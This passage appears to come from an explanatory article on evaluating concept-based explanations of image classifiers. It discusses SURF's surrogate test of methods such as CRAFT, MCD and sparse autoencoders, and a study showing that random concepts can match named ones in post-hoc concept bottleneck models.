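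SURF treats a concept's importance as a weight in a sum, but CRAFT's importances are Sobol indices, which are shares of variance. Although the five concepts account exactly for both logits of the zebra photograph, multiplying their amounts by their Sobol indices gives a zebra logit of 1.9 instead of 6.6 and a horse logit of 1.0 instead of 4.85. The predicted label is still zebra, but the logit error is 4.3 and the probability error is 0.15, both worse than for stripes alone with the correct weight.

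Something similar probably explains why CRAFT's labels are mostly correct but its probabilities are very poor. Kumar and Ahuja could fairly reply that a reader who sees "stripes: 88%" has no better way to get back to the prediction. But that is a complaint about what CRAFT displays, and it doesn't show that CRAFT found the wrong concepts, or too few.

MCD and HU-MCD had an advantage here because Kumar and Ahuja calculated these two methods' importances from the network's own weights, with a separate weight for every direction in each subspace. The sum is then exact except for MCD's remainder, which SURF leaves out because a reader can't interpret it. MCD's error is therefore the part of each logit that its concepts don't cover.

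"Five concepts per class" also means different things in different rows of the table. For MCD it means five subspaces, which averaged 44 directions each in Vielhaben and colleagues' experiments on another network. The sparse autoencoder had 505 concepts shared by all classes, and five could be active at once. ConceptSHAP had 100 shared concepts, and each class got the five most important ones.

Another difficulty is that SURF checks the scores of all 101 classes for every image, while all the methods except ConceptSHAP and the sparse autoencoder find a class's concepts only in images of that class. For a zebra photograph, SURF also needs a score for "horse", which it computes from concepts found in horse photographs. If the network treats stripes as evidence against "horse", those concepts will probably not include stripes, because horses have none. Kumar and Ahuja themselves give this as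 a main reason for the high errors.

The demand is fair if the reader wants to know why the network preferred "zebra" to "horse", because answering that requires both scores to be right. A reader who wants to know only what raised the zebra score doesn't need the horse score to be right, and for that purpose SURF makes class-specific explanations look worse than they are.

SURF also applies only to the final layer, because a weighted sum can't represent how concepts interact in earlier layers. If an earlier layer responded to whichever was stronger, flank stripes or leg stripes, SURF would give a correct description of that rule a poor score. Kumar and Ahuja leave earlier layers to future work.

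### What a plateau measures

Kumar and Ahuja also repeated the test on the 101-class network with more and more concepts per class. CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE improved slightly at best, and some got worse on one or both errors. The sparse autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off. Kumar and Ahuja suggest that the point where they level off is a natural choice for the number of concepts, and it is less arbitrary than a default of 10 or 25.

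However, the plateau is an unreliable estimate of how many concepts a class needs. In the random check, using a class's own weight vector as the only concept gave no error, so with the best possible concepts the error is zero from the first concept onwards. Any further concepts a method needs to reach its plateau are due to the method rather than the class.

The shapes of the curves fit this reading. MCD's error is whatever its subspaces leave uncovered, and more subspaces usually cover more, so the error should fall steadily and then plateau for almost any class. CRAFT's importances are on the wrong scale for the surrogate, and adding concepts doesn't correct the scale, so a flat curve for CRAFT doesn't show that five concepts were enough.

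The methods do not level off at the same number of concepts, so their scores are weaker evidence about the class than they would be if unrelated methods agreed. FACE's deletion and insertion scores stopped improving at about 25 concepts, while CRAFT, which also uses non-negative matrix factorisation, gained little under SURF however many concepts it used. Even the two methods with regular curves rank differently depending on the number of concepts. HU-MCD had lower errors than MCD with few concepts and higher errors with many, although the HU-MCD paper had concluded from deletion tests that HU-MCD was more faithful.

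A plateau is still useful to someone who has already chosen a method, since concepts beyond it make the explanation longer without making it more accurate. But it doesn't show whether people can recognise the concepts, which SURF isn't designed to measure. This limitation matters most for sparse autoencoders, which scored best. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained autoencoders with random ones on four layers of CLIP. Some trained concepts in two layers were clearer, but many in the other two were ambiguous, and the difference from random concepts was not always sharp.

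### Random concepts in bottleneck models

Concept bottleneck models have the same problem when researchers judge them by accuracy. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied the kind that reuses a trained network. They use "faithful" differently from SURF, calling a concept layer faithful if its score for "striped" reflects whether the image shows something striped.

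On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy rose with the number of random concepts and came close to that of the network without a concept layer. Models with named concepts did only slightly better than models with the same number of random ones. The final layer had no fixed limit on concepts per class, which may be why random concepts did so much better here than in Srivastava and colleagues' ImageNet test, which used five per class.

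Schmalwasser and colleagues explain how the number of concepts can matter when their meaning doesn't. Suppose a layer has $d$ channels, but its activations $a$ lie in a flat space of only $m$ dimensions, spanned by the columns of a matrix $B$. If $P$ holds $K$ random concept vectors and $q = Pa$ holds their scores, then

$$a = B\,(PB)^{+}\,q \qquad \text{whenever } K \ge m$$

almost regardless of which random vectors were drawn. The final layer can therefore recover the original activations from $m$ random concepts, which can be far fewer than the $d$ in Srivastava and colleagues' proof.

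The invented zebra factorisation has three channels, but its activations are all mixtures of two vectors, so $m$ is 2. Take two meaningless concepts, "edges minus texture plus green" and "edges plus texture minus green". Where the image shows legs in grass, the activations for edges, texture and green are (2, 2, 3), so the two concepts score 3 and 1. Only an equal mixture of one part stripes and one part grass gives those scores, so they preserve all the information in the activations. An analyst who watched accuracy alone would see it level off at two concepts whether or not the concepts meant anything, because that number depends on the activations.

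To measure meaning directly, Schmalwasser and colleagues used drawn images of coloured, textured shapes in 36 classes, for which they knew every concept. They compared each model's learned final layer with a fixed rule that gives the right class whenever the concepts are right.

| Training of the concept layer | Concepts correct | Accuracy, learned final layer | Accuracy, fixed rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
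| Images from the task, correct labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Same images, 25% of labels randomly wrong | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Different-looking images, correct labels | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Images from the task, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Images from the task, labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

All five models classify almost perfectly with their learned final layers. With the fixed rule, VLG-CBM, the model that uses Grounding DINO's labels, barely beats random guessing at about 3%. Its learned layer had been using the scores in a way that has little to do with their names.

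Random labelling errors did almost no harm because they cancelled out in training, but systematic errors, such as labelling "boat" wherever there is water, did not cancel out. The 4% probably overstates the problem for ordinary photographs, since Grounding DINO learned from natural images and often failed to detect concepts in plain shapes on a white background. For models trained on different-looking images, Schmalwasser and colleagues check for poor transfer without concept labels from the task, by training a simple classifier to tell the two sets of images apart by their activations. The more easily the classifier succeeded, the worse the concepts transferred, with a correlation above 0.9 for the drawn shapes and above 0.85 between Broden and bird photographs.
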